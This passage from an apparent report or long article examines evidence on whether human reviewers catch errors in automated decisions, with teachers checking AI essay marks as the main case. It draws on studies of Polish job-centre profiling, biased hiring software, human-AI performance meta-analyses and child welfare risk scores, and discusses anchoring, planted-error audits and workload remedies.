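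The detention figures are weaker evidence of bad reviewing than the police figures, because a match is either correct or not, while a judge who detains someone may be considering things the tool leaves out. The racial differences are harder to excuse in this way.

Green also thinks the task itself is unreasonable. Drawing on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, he points out that institutions adopt automation because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to check that it works properly. This argument may apply less to schools, which could buy marking software to save time even if their teachers mark better.

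The 41 documents show what lawmakers assume, but the evidence that human review fails comes from other researchers' studies, many of them about crime forecasts. Experts in other fields also have trouble correcting a machine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

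### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. The system used 24 items of data, including age, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. A person's group determined what help they could apply for, and the roughly 30% in the third group were offered little in practice.

Clerks made the final decision and could reject the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

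We don't know how many classifications were wrong, but the clerks can't have corrected more than they overrode. If the system had put 10% of people in the wrong group, the clerks would have fixed at most a tenth of those errors, even if every override was right.

Automation bias probably does not fully explain this, because many of the staff had a low opinion of the machine. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

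Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the same system in *How Context Matters* and argues that researchers have focused on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. She finds that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology all shaped how caseworkers supervised the system. Training about automation bias would do little for a teacher who already knows a mark is wrong but expects trouble for changing it.

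### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Reviewers can also disagree with a machine often and still pick up its bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

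1. Members of the public did an arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. About a third had no software, a third had the generic version and a third had the fair one.

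The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both versions equally often, so the warning made no apparent difference.

The professionals did not follow either version closely. Even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs well.

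The recommendations still affected who was chosen. Professionals who worked without the software favoured women on average. Those who used the fair version showed no such preference, and those who used the generic version favoured men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

The choices were artificial, since each applicant was described by only six characteristics in a table. But the result suggests that frequent overrides don't prove a reviewer is independent. A teacher might change a fifth of the software's marks and still mark down essays by non-native speakers because the software did.

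In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the machine and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Most teachers who check machine marks would have the same complaint, because nobody later tells them what mark an essay deserved.

### When the person is better than the machine

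The broadest evidence comes from two reviews of experiments, both by the same researchers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. The researchers measured differences in units of standard deviation so they could compare different kinds of task.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Results varied widely, and much depended on whether the people or the AI performed better on their own. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

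One set of experiments that they cite shows the difference clearly. The researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both tasks. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, their changes introduced more errors than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

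Language models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

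Both reviews measure overall performance, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors people caught. People with AI may beat people alone just because the AI is good. A school deciding whether to add a teacher to its marking software needs to compare the combination with the software alone. The average result of that comparison is discouraging if the software marks better than the teacher.

Whether the software or a teacher marks better depends on the subject and the teacher. In the Durham study of physics essays, one experienced marker's ranking of the scripts barely predicted another's. Such markers probably would not reliably catch the software's mistakes. Trained examiners who share a mark scheme are much more likely to catch them.

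### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging study of real reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the county's records, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss cases with the highest scores.

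The county later discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some inputs, often by wrongly recording zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

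This happened during ordinary work with real families, which makes it more persuasive than many laboratory experiments. However, the displayed scores were usually close to those the software would have calculated without the glitch. The study shows that workers resisted the effects of faulty inputs, but not whether they could recognise a case that the software misjudged when its inputs were correct.

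They also had information the software lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and could look up the family's records themselves. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found something similar in a randomised trial in another US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some families and not for others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing the number of investigations.

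The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to consider the current allegation in light of the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to calculate this rather than test it directly, because the agency could not legally or practically let software decide for some families.

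A teacher checking an essay mark usually has no such advantage, because the software has read the same essay. The child welfare studies give good reason to expect teachers to notice when the software has missed the third page, but much less reason to expect them to notice when it has slightly undervalued an argument.

### Teachers who see the machine's mark first

Researchers seem to have run few experiments in which teachers see a machine's mark before giving their own, so it is uncertain how strongly the machine's mark influences them. This is surprising, given how many schools and vendors rely on teacher review.

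Studies of marking accuracy measure how often the software is wrong but not what a teacher does about it, because in most of them people and software mark separately. Sapkota and Murshed, for example, describe a system in which the model proposes marks and the instructor stays responsible for the final grade, but their accuracy figures compare the model's marks with human ones. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) instead uses the comparison to look for inconsistencies in the instructor's marking.

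Researchers in medicine have a method that would work for teachers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants estimated a percentage alone and again with an AI's prediction. This makes it possible to measure anchoring, the pull that a number already seen exerts on one's own estimate. Adapted to marking, the formula is

pull = |*F* − *T*| ÷ (|*F* − *M*| + |*F* − *T*|)

where *T* is the teacher's first mark, *M* is the machine's and *F* is the teacher's final mark. A teacher who ignores the machine scores 0, and one who adopts its mark scores 1. If the teacher first gives 64, the software proposes 58 and the teacher settles on 61, the pull is 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5. If the teacher settles on 59, it is 5 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 0.83.

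A strong pull towards the machine's mark can be justified, because the essay may really deserve 59. So *Stuck on Suggestions* also counts the cases in which the participant was right alone but followed the AI into an error, as a share of all assessments made with the AI. A school would learn more from the share of the machine's errors that misled teachers. If the software got 80 of 1,000 marks wrong and misled teachers on 20 of them, the paper's rate would be only 2%, but teachers would have been misled by a quarter of the errors.

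A proper experiment would also have some teachers mark twice without seeing a machine mark, because people change their minds on a second reading anyway. The machine's mark may well have a strong influence on how teachers mark essays. No single fact proves that a machine mark of 58 is wrong, so a teacher who was leaning towards 62 can easily decide that 58 is fair.

### Marking first and planting errors

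The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have teachers enter their own mark before they see the machine's. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back AI decisions until the end to reduce anchoring. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve the results.

The software then acts as a second marker and saves no marking time. This may improve the grades but will disappoint a school that bought it to reduce teachers' hours. The school would also need to keep the first mark on record and decide what happens when the two marks differ. If the teacher sees a gap of six marks and quietly moves to the machine's mark, that mark has still anchored the teacher's judgment, only at a later stage. A second teacher who has seen neither mark could settle the larger gaps.

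As in the earlier check on proposed fails, teachers could mark only a random sample blind, which would take less work. If their marks differed from the software's by an average of six points in that sample, but by only two when they saw its mark first, the proposed marks would be influencing the teachers'.

Planted errors test reviewers' attention more directly. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the technique because people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. As automated systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and probably catch a smaller share of them.

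Planting 40 wrong marks among 400, as suggested earlier, would give a direct but rough estimate of the share of errors that teachers catch. If teachers caught 20 of the 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. An estimate for a single teacher with ten planted errors would be nearly useless, so a school should pool the results across teachers.

The planted errors also have to be realistic. Any teacher will notice a mark of 20 on an excellent essay, but a 58 that should be 64 is much harder to detect and may still leave a student with a lower grade. Real mistakes from earlier audits are probably the best ones to use. The school must remove every planted mark before it releases the results. It should also check how many correct marks the teachers changed, since a teacher who expects planted errors everywhere will catch more of them but also change more marks that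 were right.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from software, and did worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The 2024 review found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. These results may be compatible, because a good explanation could make people follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong.

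### Override rates and workloads

Schools can easily count how often teachers change a mark, and a rate near zero, as in Poland, is a reason to investigate. But the rate doesn't measure whether the changes improve the results. Reviewers A and B change similar shares of the marks, 5.8% and 5.2%, but one of them makes the results worse.

A target for how many marks teachers change would do harm. If a school required them to change at least 5% to prove their independence, some would change marks that were right. Green also objects to rules that expect regular overrides, arguing that an institution should improve or stop using software so unreliable that people must constantly correct it.

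Checking the overrides themselves would be more useful. A panel could re-mark 100 of the scripts whose marks teachers changed, without knowing which of the two earlier marks was the teacher's. If the teacher's mark is the better one in well over half of them, review is probably helping. The school should also look at which students benefit, because teachers might mostly raise the marks of students whose handwriting they recognise. This check would miss errors that teachers left alone, so the school would still need a random audit.

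Smaller workloads address one of the clearest reasons reviewers fail to correct the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on software, and the Polish clerks said they were short of time. There seems to be no good estimate of how many more errors a teacher catches when given six minutes per essay instead of one.

Even so, reviewing fewer scripts can leave fewer wrong marks. Suppose a school has 20 hours of teachers' time for its 1,000 scripts. If the teachers review every script, they have 72 seconds for each, and they might perform like Reviewer B and leave about 84 wrong marks. If they review only the 200 most doubtful scripts, they have six minutes for each. Suppose those 200 include 50 of the 80 errors, and the teachers now correct 60% of the errors they see but still change 3% of the right marks to wrong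 ones. They fix 30 errors and add four or five, which leaves about 55 wrong marks across all 1,000 scripts.

Most of the gain comes from having teachers review the scripts that contain marking errors, so it depends on a good rule for choosing those scripts. The arrangement also leaves 800 students with a mark that no person has considered, which the law may not allow however good the results are.

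Teachers could also do the judging themselves instead of checking a finished mark, while the software finds the passages relevant to each part of the mark scheme and adds up the marks. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance.

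### Proof before use

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a public body uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a report that justifies using the algorithm at all and shows that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

A public body could not combine human judgment with an algorithm unless it had evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use the system. The body would keep monitoring the reviewers after adopting the system.

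The software's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A multiple-choice test needs little discretion, so reliable software could do most of the marking, and Green warns that too much human involvement may make such decisions worse. Essays need much more discretion, so people would normally mark them without software unless rigorous research showed that it helped.

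This seems a reasonable demand of an exam board, which has thousands of old scripts and trained examiners to test. A school with one history teacher could not run such experiments, so the vendor would have to. The results might not apply to a school with different pupils and less time, but a vendor that advertises teacher review as a safeguard should still be able to say how many errors teachers catch. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking anyone who mentions a "human in the loop" what effect that human has and what evidence there is for it.

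Lazcoz and de Hert argue that human review also serves accountability. A teacher who misses half of the software's wrong marks can still explain a grade, hear a complaint and report that the software seems to mark dialogues incorrectly.

Green argues that a weak reviewer can make an institution less accountable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. As in Elish's cases, the people using the system were blamed for a decision made higher up.

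The reply is stronger for appeals than for routine checks. Students who appeal are more likely than others to have a wrong mark, and they can tell the reviewer where to look. If ten of 40 appealed marks are wrong, even Reviewer B, who does harm when checking every script, corrects three and changes only about one correct mark to a wrong one.

Green shares Huq's worry about who appeals. That worry is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but not a reason to abolish them.

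Organisations that keep human reviewers for the sake of accountability can also check how well they perform. Levitina wants organisations to keep human review and continuously assess how well it works, including the reviewers' competence and conduct. A school that did this might find that one teacher's changes are usually wrong, and could give that teacher more training or a different job.
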